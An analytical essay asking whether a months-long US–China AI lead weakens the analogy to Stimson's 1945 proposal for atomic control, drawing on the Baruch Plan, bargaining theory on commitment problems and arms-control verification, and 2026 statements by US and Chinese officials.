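# Does a Narrow US–China AI Gap Undermine the Analogy to the 1945 Atomic Offer?

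## The 1945 proposals and the monopoly behind them

In September 1945, five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, proposed that the United States make an offer directly to the Soviet Union to limit the atomic bomb. No other country had one at the time. Stimson's proposal and several others from 1944 to 1946 have since become a reference point for people who think about artificial intelligence. Some of them argue that the United States, which currently leads in AI, should make China a similar offer while it is still ahead. This would be a leader's offer, meaning a proposal by the state ahead in a technology to give up or share part of its advantage in return for agreed limits. The obvious weakness in the comparison is that the United States had a monopoly on the bomb until 1949 but has none in AI, where Chinese models trail American ones by months.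 The two countries may be in near-parity, meaning a gap so small that either side could plausibly be ahead before they concluded an agreement. The question is whether the case for an early offer still holds despite that difference.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run models.

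### From Bohr's appeals to the Baruch Plan

The idea of approaching Moscow early predates the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England about the joint American-British atomic bomb project. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he suggested to both that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations on "international control", the term then used for regulating atomic weapons and the science and materials behind them.

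Bohr's reasoning applied whatever the size of the American lead. In a memorandum of July 1944, quoted in his 1950 open letter to the United Nations (*Bohr Letter to UN*), he warned that without agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He thought early consultation among wartime allies would create some of the confidence that control would need. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that he initially left stages, verification and the disposal of existing weapons unspecified. His second memorandum, of March 1945, called for universal access to scientific findings, international control over every major industrial and military enterprise, and a standing committee of experts to adjust the rules as the technology changed.

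Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. In their Hyde Park note of September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected any announcement to the world, planned to keep collaborating with each other after the war, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, thought Roosevelt seemed to believe that Washington and London could keep the technology to themselves and police the peace with it. He disliked the idea, and told his colleague James Conant in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that it might drive Russia into an extraordinary secret effort and lead to a clash some twenty years later. On 30 September Bush and Conant put their own view to Stimson in a paper. They held that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, as the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* summarizes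 it. They proposed free exchange of scientific information under an international organization, whose inspectors would have access to every atomic laboratory, plant and military facility in the world. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reports that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg think Bush and Conant wrote to rid senior officials of the belief that a lasting monopoly was possible. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the paper to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

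By the spring of 1945 Roosevelt was dead, and the few people who knew about the bomb disagreed about how to use the American lead. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw it as a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Bush and Conant still favored exchange. A committee under Stimson tentatively chose to pursue both superiority and agreement, and on 6 June Stimson assured President Truman that the United States would disclose no secrets until a system of control existed.

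Five days later, in *The Franck Report*, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) made a bolder proposal that the United States demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, and declare itself ready to renounce the weapon if others joined in supervising it. They thought an unannounced attack on a Japanese city would lose the country the trust it needed to propose abolition afterward. If agreement was out of reach, they thought the United States should put off revealing the bomb for as long as it could, because a race would begin the morning after, and delaying it would give the United States a larger head start.

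People who compare AI with the 1945 atomic offer usually mean Stimson's memorandum of 11 September 1945, *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. Stimson recommended approaching Moscow directly, after discussion with the British. The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one in war without the others' consent. The three might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, followed by the United Nations.

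Stimson stressed above all that the proposal should come from the United States. He thought the Soviets would take an American proposal seriously, but not one from an assembly in which many small nations had a voice. Robert Patterson, his deputy and successor, observed that the offer did not require the United States to reveal how to build the bomb.

Truman put the matter to his cabinet on 21 September. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) record Stimson's opening position as "we do not have a secret to give away". Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Patterson and several others agreed with him. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson objected, asking whether the country would give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that it had scrapped part of its navy after the previous war and then gone to sleep until Pearl Harbor. The Attorney General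 and the Secretary of Agriculture sided with Vinson. A third group, led by J. A. Krug, wanted to wait; Krug favored six months. Truman said he was thinking of exchanging only scientific knowledge and withholding industrial knowledge.

Patterson and Acheson then backed Stimson in writing. In his memorandum, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, Acheson called continued secrecy futile and dangerous. He recommended a gradual exchange of scientific information with the Soviets, leading both sides to renounce further weapons work, subject to inspection.

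The United States never sent Stimson's offer to Moscow in the form he gave it. A staged plan that Bush drew up in November 1945 replaced it. The plan began with scientific exchange, moved on to inspection and the sharing of practical know-how, and converted American bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes took up the plan after a change of mind that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to his discovery that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He presented a State Department version at the Moscow conference in December, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. This was the closest the United States came to a direct approach, and it produced the kind of international forum that Stimson had advised against.

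The State Department had the most detailed plan of the period drawn up for that commission. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspection alone would not be enough and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissionable raw material and run every activity with a military use. Its plants would be spread among nations so that no state would gain much if the scheme collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to present the American position, kept the authority in his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), but also demanded guaranteed punishment for violators and an end to the great powers' veto in atomic matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

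Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's version began with a survey of Soviet resources, so Moscow would have revealed secrets when Washington had revealed very little. They call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could withdraw partway through and lose little.

| | Stimson, September 1945 | Baruch, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The Soviet Union, after talks with Britain | A United Nations commission |
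| First American step | Stop work on bombs if the other two also stop | Explain the proposals; wait for the treaty |
| Existing bombs | Impound them under a three-power agreement | Dispose of them once controls operate |
| Safeguard | Consent of all three governments before any use | International ownership, inspection, punishment without veto |

The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946, which amounted to a rejection. The vote is poor evidence about whether Stimson's proposal would have succeeded, because nobody put his terms to Stalin and they differed from Baruch's on nearly every point Stimson thought important. His version might also have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of international control overdetermined, given how far apart the two powers' expectations were and how quickly mistrust had grown since early 1945.

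### How clear the monopoly was

Nobody in Washington doubted that only the United States had the bomb, but estimates of how long its monopoly would last differed by a factor of five. The estimates below come from the documents already described, except for the Joint Chiefs' figure, which comes from a short survey of such estimates, Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).

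| Forecaster | Made in | Time allowed | Bomb due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years at most | 1947–48 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years from the first demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Groves | 1945 | Twenty years | 1965 |
| Stimson's expert advisers | September 1945 | Four to twenty years | 1949–65 |
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* | March 1946 | Five to twenty years until the situation "changed profoundly" | 1951–66 |
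| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1940s | Not stated | Mid- to late 1950s |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, forty-nine months after the first American test. The Chicago scientists had predicted this correctly. Bush and Conant's estimate was a year or two too early, while almost everybody else's was too late. Groves, who knew more than anyone about what it took to build a bomb, overestimated the time by sixteen years. The estimates did not improve as the date approached. According to Marginal Revolution, many Kremlinologists in 1948 still thought a Soviet bomb was five to ten years away, and only the Air Force got it right. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

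The arsenal behind the monopoly was small. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson in a *Memorandum* (1945) that he expected to have an implosion bomb ready to drop every ten days from late August, or about thirty-six a year. The actual stockpile was still below twenty in 1947, on Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, and above a hundred in 1949, when the monopoly ended. Stimson's offer to impound the bombs on hand therefore covered fewer than twenty weapons. The industry that made the bombs was the larger asset, because a rival would have to build something comparable from nothing. The uranium works in Tennessee alone had some 47,000 operating staff and 32,000 construction workers in the spring of 1945.

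It would also need ore, which the United States and Britain tried to control to make the monopoly last. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up a joint purchasing body, the Combined Development Trust, with $25 million to spend. That September the two governments reached an agreement with Belgium that gave them a large quantity of uranium from the Congo, by far the richest known source, and some control over the ore there for a further ten years. By 3 December 1945, according to Groves (1945), the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

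The rest of his report was less reassuring. Over a ten-year horizon, including large low-grade deposits that a state might work without regard to cost, the group's share fell to 35 percent, with the remainder in Russia and Argentina. Groves judged Russian ore far inferior and probably out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". That exception was important because a government that wanted the bomb badly enough had no reason to treat cost as an obstacle. Groves also conceded that no one could buy up the whole world's supply, and he estimated that an atomic project could get by on a working stock of about a hundred tons of uranium and thorium. The Chicago scientists had already written in June that the Soviet Union occupied a fifth of the earth's land surface, and that the chance it held no large uranium reserves was too small to build a security policy on.

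The project's secrecy was less secure than its ore supply. Groves told Stimson that Soviet diplomats and agents had been trying to get details of the project since early 1943. The Atomic Archive notes that Bohr believed the Russians had known of it since 1942, which was part of his case for openness. When Truman casually mentioned to Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin already knew about it from his spies.

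The value of the espionage depends on what the monopoly consisted of. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants divided it into knowledge and physical facilities. Theoretical knowledge could be passed on in conversation or in a written note, and a rival who had it could skip designs that did not work and carry out several steps at once. They guessed that full disclosure of theory might save such a rival a year or so, or possibly nothing. Facilities and practical experience could not be passed on that way, and without them even a well-informed rival faced a program of many years. The consultants were discussing deliberate disclosure, but the same reasoning applies to theft, and it suggests that espionage shortened a lead that rested mainly on factories. It also means that the spies had already passed on part of what Stimson's critics feared giving away.

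The US atomic monopoly was real, and everyone, including Stalin, knew it, because a state either has exploded a bomb or has not. But people could only guess how long the monopoly would last, and some of the means of prolonging it were weaker than they looked.

### Whether Stimson's case rested on the length of the lead

Stimson's advisers estimated that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to get the bomb. He wrote that where the truth lay in that range was "not nearly as important to the world and civilization" as the terms on which they eventually got it, and he wanted them to be willing partners by then. A lead of only months in AI would remove his reason for an early offer if that reason was that the United States was many years ahead, but his text does not support that reading.

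Stimson argued that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb whatever the United States did, and that its behavior afterward would depend on the spirit in which it got there. If the Americans negotiated on other matters with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious, work harder on their own bomb, and be less inclined to accept limits once they had it. An early invitation might avert this. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might act in bad faith and start production somewhat sooner, but he thought the risk of embittering them was greater. He wanted a permanent settlement, and for that purpose it made little difference whether they got the bomb in five years or twenty.

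This argument requires a lead, though not a long one, because the invitation has to arrive before the other side has the weapon if it is to influence what happens "when they do get it." Stimson also relied on American primacy in another way. He believed that the world's recognition of the bomb as an American achievement was a potent lever for getting the Soviets to accept a proposal.

The length of the lead matters to one part of Stimson's argument, which he passed over quickly. He described the harm from an offer as the Soviets getting the bomb "a little sooner", which is tolerable with a lead of four years or more. If the consultants of 1946 were right that disclosing theory could save a rival up to a year or so, a four-year lead would shrink to about three. A leader only months ahead could lose its whole advantage by the same disclosure. In a close race, an offer would therefore do more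 harm without bringing more of the benefits Stimson saw in it. He had no reason to consider this because nobody in 1945 was forecasting a gap of months.

In his memorandum of support, also headed *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, Patterson reached the same recommendation by different reasoning. He cited only the upper end of the experts' range, writing that the American monopoly would end within twenty years at most and that this fact should guide policy. The limited life of the lead was his reason to act, as it had been for Bush and Conant, who expected three or four years, and for the Chicago scientists, who had their own estimate. Those who estimated the length of the lead in 1944 and 1945 and favored an approach all treated a shorter lead as a reason to hurry, so on this reading the precedent does not support the view that a short lead argues against an offer.

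A long lead was an asset to those who wanted to use it as pressure, and for a time Stimson was one of them. In May 1945 he told a colleague that the bomb gave Washington a "royal straight flush" in dealing with Moscow. At Potsdam in July, he gave Truman a paper, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, in which he doubted that any control scheme could work with a police state as a leading member. He advised going slowly and exploring how the American head start might be used to bring about freedom of speech in Russia, which would have taken years. Seven weeks later he withdrew the plan. In the letter that accompanied the September memorandum, he wrote that he still wanted the Soviet system to change but had concluded that the bomb could not serve as a direct lever for it, and that any such demand would cause so much resentment that it would defeat its purpose.

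Like the July paper, Krug's proposal to wait six months depended on the size of the lead. It looked prudent in 1945 because six months was a small part of anybody's estimate of that lead. Vinson objected that the other side would give nothing in return, and that objection would hold whether the leader was one year ahead or twenty.

### The case carried over to AI

The fullest attempt to draw lessons for AI from these years is a working paper by Zaidi and Dafoe from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They chose the episode because it is a rare case in which influential people inside a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving up that monopoly. They also note that, as with AI, decision-makers recognized the technology as powerful from the start, its effects were highly uncertain, the underlying science was moving fast, and nations were competing over it. They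 conclude cautiously that radical schemes can win wide support, even from people who think mainly in terms of national power, but that this support may be shallow or cynical, and that policy is more likely to come from muddling through than from a grand strategy.

They are just as careful about where the comparison fails. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states owned the early nuclear programs. AI research is more public and the barriers to entry are lower. Its dangers are harder to picture, and compliance with an agreement would be harder to verify. Nuclear weapons also stop adding much strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious plateau. This difference matters for any bargain between a leader and a follower, because in the nuclear case the follower could eventually stop worrying about how far behind it was. They do not list the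 size of the lead as a difference. That omission was perhaps natural in 2021, and their points about openness and low barriers come close to it, but it means the best study of the precedent does not answer the present question.

They caution that the episode is a single case and that one shock might have changed its outcome, so the outcome is less informative than the reasoning and conduct of the people involved.

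Shorter accounts tend to focus on the outcome. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It cites the later SALT agreements on American and Soviet missiles as a sign that bitter rivals can still cooperate. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) ends by suggesting that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful body with a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The version on the forum LessWrong, *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, says the negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet test ended the chance of a central atomic authority.

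If that were right, the arrival of a second nuclear power would have ended the chance of agreement, and near-parity in AI would be a bad sign. The chronology in Zaidi and Dafoe is evidence against this. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up what hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and by the end of that year the talks had failed. The monopoly lasted another two years and eight months, so its loss cannot have caused the failure.

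Judging from the whole record, a leader's offer needs four conditions: a known lead, something to give up, time to negotiate, and a rival willing to negotiate while behind. Measured against these conditions, the American position in 1945 was less favorable than its monopoly suggests.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments both knew that the United States was ahead in atomic weapons, and the Soviet government responded by speeding up its own project. They could agree on who was ahead without measuring the lead or knowing how many years it was.

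The United States also had things to give up, though some were more useful for bargaining than others. The 1946 consultants listed ore supplies, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the stocks of fissionable material and of bombs, and the laboratory at Los Alamos. The United States could hand over most of these gradually and, at least in the early stages, take them back. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the facilities would still be on American soil. In *Supplementing Memorandum of November 5*, Bush and Groves suggested an even smaller concession. The United States would go on producing bomb material but store it as bars, unassembled and open to inspectors once an inspection system worked, and would accept only some delay before it could use them. Knowledge, however, could not be taken back once shared, and by 1945 the Soviets had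 obtained part of it without giving anything in return.

There turned out to be plenty of time to negotiate. Baruch's speech came nine months after Stimson's memorandum, the final vote fifteen months after, and the Soviet test almost four years after. American officials could not have been sure of that margin, but even the shortest forecast available in September 1945 would have allowed two years of talks.

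Of the conditions for a deal, a leading country has the least control over whether a rival that is behind will negotiate. Stalin agreed to the United Nations commission in December 1945, when he had no bomb. But the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then followed its work closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate answered with a plan under which the Americans would disarm first.

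## The view that near-parity makes an offer less feasible

Stimson could propose that the United States stop making a weapon that no other country could make. The United States cannot make a comparable offer on AI, because China already makes models nearly as good as the American ones. The simplest argument against the 1945 analogy starts from this difference. A leader's offer is a trade, and a country only months ahead may have nothing to offer that its rival would make concessions to get.

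### What a lead of months can buy

An offer is worth more to a rival the longer the rival would otherwise go without what is offered. Even on the shortest forecast of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb, Stimson's terms in September 1945 would have spared it two years of facing American bombs with none of its own. If the United States offered today to keep its best model out of military use, China would benefit only until it had an equally good model, but it would have to accept limits that lasted much longer in return.

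That interval has shrunk quickly. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The lead fell to months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and in July 2026 new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba seemed to cut it to weeks. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published Chow's article, and other estimates are longer, but few people now estimate the lead in years.

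The argument works better for models than for the chips that run them. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that China has criticized these export controls for constraining its companies. China would not object to being denied technology it expected to have within weeks. Washington therefore has something to trade, but the offer would differ from Stimson's because lifting export controls would help the follower speed up, whereas he proposed that the leader stop.

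A rival that expects to catch up also has a reason to wait. Signing now may lock it into second place, when in a year it can negotiate as an equal. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*) interpreted American talk in September 2026 of a slowdown as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the talk began with Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, and four months earlier Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

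Waiting is a good strategy only for a follower that is fairly sure of catching up. If the leader might pull away, the follower would do better to settle while the gap is small. China's public position does not look like that of a government that means to wait. When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi showed some openness to limits, saying that AI should always remain "under human control", while Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". But Xi's remark did not commit him to anything, and a government that meant to wait could have said the same.

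### The fear of losing first place

A country that pauses AI development for six months while its rival continues would lose a six-month lead but keep most of a four-year one. American officials made versions of this argument throughout 2026.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's "AI czar", warned in June that the United States led by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down jointly, and several officials objected on similar grounds. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI companies should answer for what they build, but that it was important to stay ahead.

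Trump gave the shortest version of this view when he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," in remarks that Garekar quotes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). He added that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way. According to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), he also argued that winning would itself help deal with the technology's risks. He had already ordered agencies in January 2025 to plan for sustaining American dominance in AI.

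Of these four, only Sacks based his argument on the lead being small. Trump's reasoning would apply equally to a ten-year lead, and he called the warnings about AI a hoax, so he would presumably refuse an offer to China whatever the gap. Sacks was not entirely consistent, though. In September he wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If the leading American companies took that advice, the lead would shrink just as it would under regulation.

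More importantly, these officials were mostly arguing against restraint by the United States alone. Amodei had instead asked for safety standards coordinated among democratic governments, and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains the logic of one such proposal. A laboratory that pauses alone falls behind without making anyone safer, so the United States and China have to pause together, with effective verification. If both countries pause, the lead stays the same. The objection to a joint pause then has to be that China would not keep its promise, or that the United States could not rely on it.

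### The commitment problem

Political scientists have a general account of why such promises fail. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the premise that war is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may not reach it because neither knows how strong or determined the other is. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side expects to be stronger later and cannot credibly promise to keep to the terms, because no authority above the two states can enforce them.

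Fearon's argument holds even if no one is greedy or mistaken. A rising state may sincerely want a deal today, but both sides know it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state may then fight early because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it never expects an attack. He gives the example of Russia before 1914, which was growing stronger and might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making.

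Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 a year. A fight would permanently give the winner everything but destroy a tenth of it, leaving 90 a year. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight today, so fighting now is worth 54 a year to it. The follower's chance is 40 percent and will rise next year.

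| | Follower's chance rises to 60 percent | Follower's chance rises to 45 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's yearly return from fighting now | 54 | 54 |
| Least the follower will accept after the shift | 54 | 40.5 |
| What a deal then leaves the leader | 46 | 59.5 |
| Leader's choice | Fight | Make a deal |

In the first case, the follower could try to prevent a fight by giving the leader all 100 in the first year. The leader would be 46 better off that year than if it had fought, but 8 worse off in every later year, and worse off overall by the seventh year. The follower cannot promise the leader more in those later years, because after the shift it could always get 54 by fighting. Under Powell's rule, a sufficiently patient leader fights if the shift in probability, multiplied by the share of the benefits that survives a fight, is larger than the share that the fight destroys. If a fight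 destroys a tenth of the benefits, the threshold is a shift of about 11 percentage points.

One can apply this to AI by replacing the war with an all-out race, in which the leader spends heavily to make a temporary advantage permanent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this connection directly and gives a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier treaties. Each government would have to rely on the other's goodwill, and neither could do much to make its own promises believable.

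The commitment problem is a serious obstacle to any agreement on AI, but it is not clear that near-parity makes it worse. In Powell's model, the danger comes from the size of the coming shift in power. In 1945 that shift was enormous, from one atomic power to two. If China closes a six-month gap, the balance of power may hardly move, which would make a deal easier in the model. The commitment problem counts against an offer in a close race only if a few months can decide the outcome, for example because the first country to cross some threshold gains far more than the second. Powell found that sudden jumps matter in the same way when states bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. People who expect such a threshold in AI have good reason to doubt a rival's promises, much more than people who expect gradual progress do.

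Fearon also says that a rising state may want to limit or hand over the sources of its new strength, if it can, because that removes the other side's reason to fight. For China this might mean accepting a cap on compute, and the United States would need a way to check that China kept to it.

### What inspectors would learn

Verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement, can itself be an obstacle. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit what it has learned. If catching cheating requires revealing more than that limit allows, no agreement is possible.

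The minimum share of attempts that monitors must catch rises if a cheater could succeed faster. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a state, a successful secret program would be worth 50, and each attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding before the other side can react, cheating gains the state 4 on average. A 40 percent chance of losing the agreement would cancel that gain and deter the state. Success would expose the program anyway, so monitors need to catch only a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success doubles to one in five, cheating gains the state 9, and monitors must catch seven-eighths of them.

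Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the arms talks between the world wars. The naval powers limited large warships without any inspections, since a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. They could not limit aircraft this way, because factories that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had in stock, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq in the 1990s, the sites that inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

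AI looks more like aircraft than battleships, because the same data centers can train commercial and military models. Satellites can help estimate a data center's capacity, as the LessWrong essay points out, but it is much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms are running inside. An inspector who went in to find out might also learn how the leader trains its models. That leak could erase a six-month lead as surely as deliberate disclosure would.

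A small lead does limit the damage in one respect, because a rival only weeks behind already knows most of what an inspector could discover. Governments could also employ a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying. Coe and Vaynman suggest this but add that states may fear their rivals would infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

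Their most surprising result is that speed alone does not rule out an agreement. In their model, if inspection gave away nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would gain nothing it could not have had without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race. For AI, much therefore depends on whether engineers can find ways to check what a data center is doing without exposing how it does it.

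### Negotiating time and lead time

Arms control is slow: the United States took nine months, from Stimson's memorandum to Baruch's speech, just to reach the opening of formal talks, and the SALT I missile talks took about thirty months, from November 1969 to May 1972. The table compares both periods with the time from Stimson's memorandum to the first Soviet bomb test, and with the low and high ends of Sacks's estimate for AI.

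| Lead | Length | Nine months, as a share of the lead | Thirty months, as a share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, from September 1945 | 47 months | 19 percent | 64 percent |
| AI, Sacks's upper figure | 9 months | 100 percent | 333 percent |
| AI, Sacks's lower figure | 6 months | 150 percent | 500 percent |

The United States could have held talks as long as SALT I and ended them with its atomic monopoly intact. In AI, just preparing an opening position at the pace of 1945 would use up the entire lead that Sacks described. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Talks as long as SALT I would have taken more than half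 of that time.

The comparison treats a lead as if it must run out over time. The American atomic monopoly ended on a particular day, but a country that trails by six months in AI may still trail by six months when the talks end, because the leader has kept advancing too. Any particular model does become less important over time. An agreement that named the best systems of the day would therefore be out of date before anyone signed it, while one that capped compute or set rules for testing new models might still be current.

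Nine months is also a poor measure of how fast governments can move, because Washington spent much of that time deciding what it wanted and drafting plans. Byrnes got Stalin to agree to a United Nations commission little more than three months after Stimson's memorandum.

### Talks without a freeze, and narrow limits

Much of the case against an offer depends on the assumption that it would begin with a pause. Stimson's proposal did, but the United States went on making bombs throughout the talks on Baruch's plan. A government that kept developing AI while it negotiated would risk little of its lead until there was an agreement to sign. Its rival would also keep developing AI, so the talks would not make anyone safer before then, and some supporters of an agreement would find that unacceptable.

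An agreement also doesn't have to cover the whole technology. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials eventually realized they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, they asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Coe and Vaynman credit the new inspection arrangements, along with a Soviet reassessment of the risks, with making the treaty possible.

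Poor relations need not prevent agreements of this kind. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have managed arms control in both tense and calmer periods, though each time they had to balance transparency against secrecy. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change inside a rival state can even help. Governments that had relied on informal understandings turn to lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while governments that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Uncertainty over which country is ahead, however, may not have the same effect.

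Narrow limits are easier to agree on partly because they leave so much out. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s held back the building of large warships for more than a decade, while the same governments kept competing in aircraft and land forces. A similar agreement on AI might cover one dangerous use, or one kind of facility that is easy to monitor. The United States could sign it without giving up its lead, but the AI race would continue.

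## The view that a shrinking lead makes an offer more urgent

If a lead of a few months gives the United States little advantage now, a shorter lead will give it even less. Several writers accept this and conclude that the United States should negotiate with China soon. Patterson and Bush reasoned the same way about the atomic bomb.

Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, and the political scientist Graham Allison made an early case for prompt US–China talks on AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and that this gave the two countries a "narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines against the most dangerous uses. They proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping talk privately around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San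 Francisco, then appoint an advisory group of scientists from both countries. Formal negotiations and an international agency could come later. Allison (2024) still recommended the article a year later as a good starting point.

They urged haste because they wanted restraints in place before each society built AI into its security structure, which had little to do with the American lead. The opportunity presumably also ends once other countries can train such models. They did not propose that the leading country make an offer. They dismissed the boldest ideas of 2023, including a six-month pause, as repeats of nuclear-era schemes that failed because leading states would have had to subordinate their sovereignty. The article therefore supports early talks, but the case for an early offer needs further arguments.

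### An advantage that runs out

On this view, American superiority in AI is a wasting asset, one that loses value over time, like a lease with a few years left. An owner who cannot stop the decline does better to sell early, so for those who hold this view the only question is what Washington can get in exchange.

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, made a cautious version of this case in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written as Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. He argued that the United States had leverage over the inputs China needs to reach the frontier and should use it. He wanted a joint statement to include one sentence acknowledging shared risks from AI, and each side to appoint an official with the authority to work on two of them, weaponization and runaway systems. He also wanted tighter export controls at the same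 time. His proposal is much smaller than Stimson's because it would use the American lead to get China to listen without giving up any of that lead.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

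The Trump administration has already traded some of its leverage for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how in August 2025 the administration let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China on condition that 15 percent of the revenue went to the US Treasury. By December it had approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip, the H200. This should alarm anyone who thinks the American advantage is running out, because a share of chip revenue places no limit on what China does with AI.

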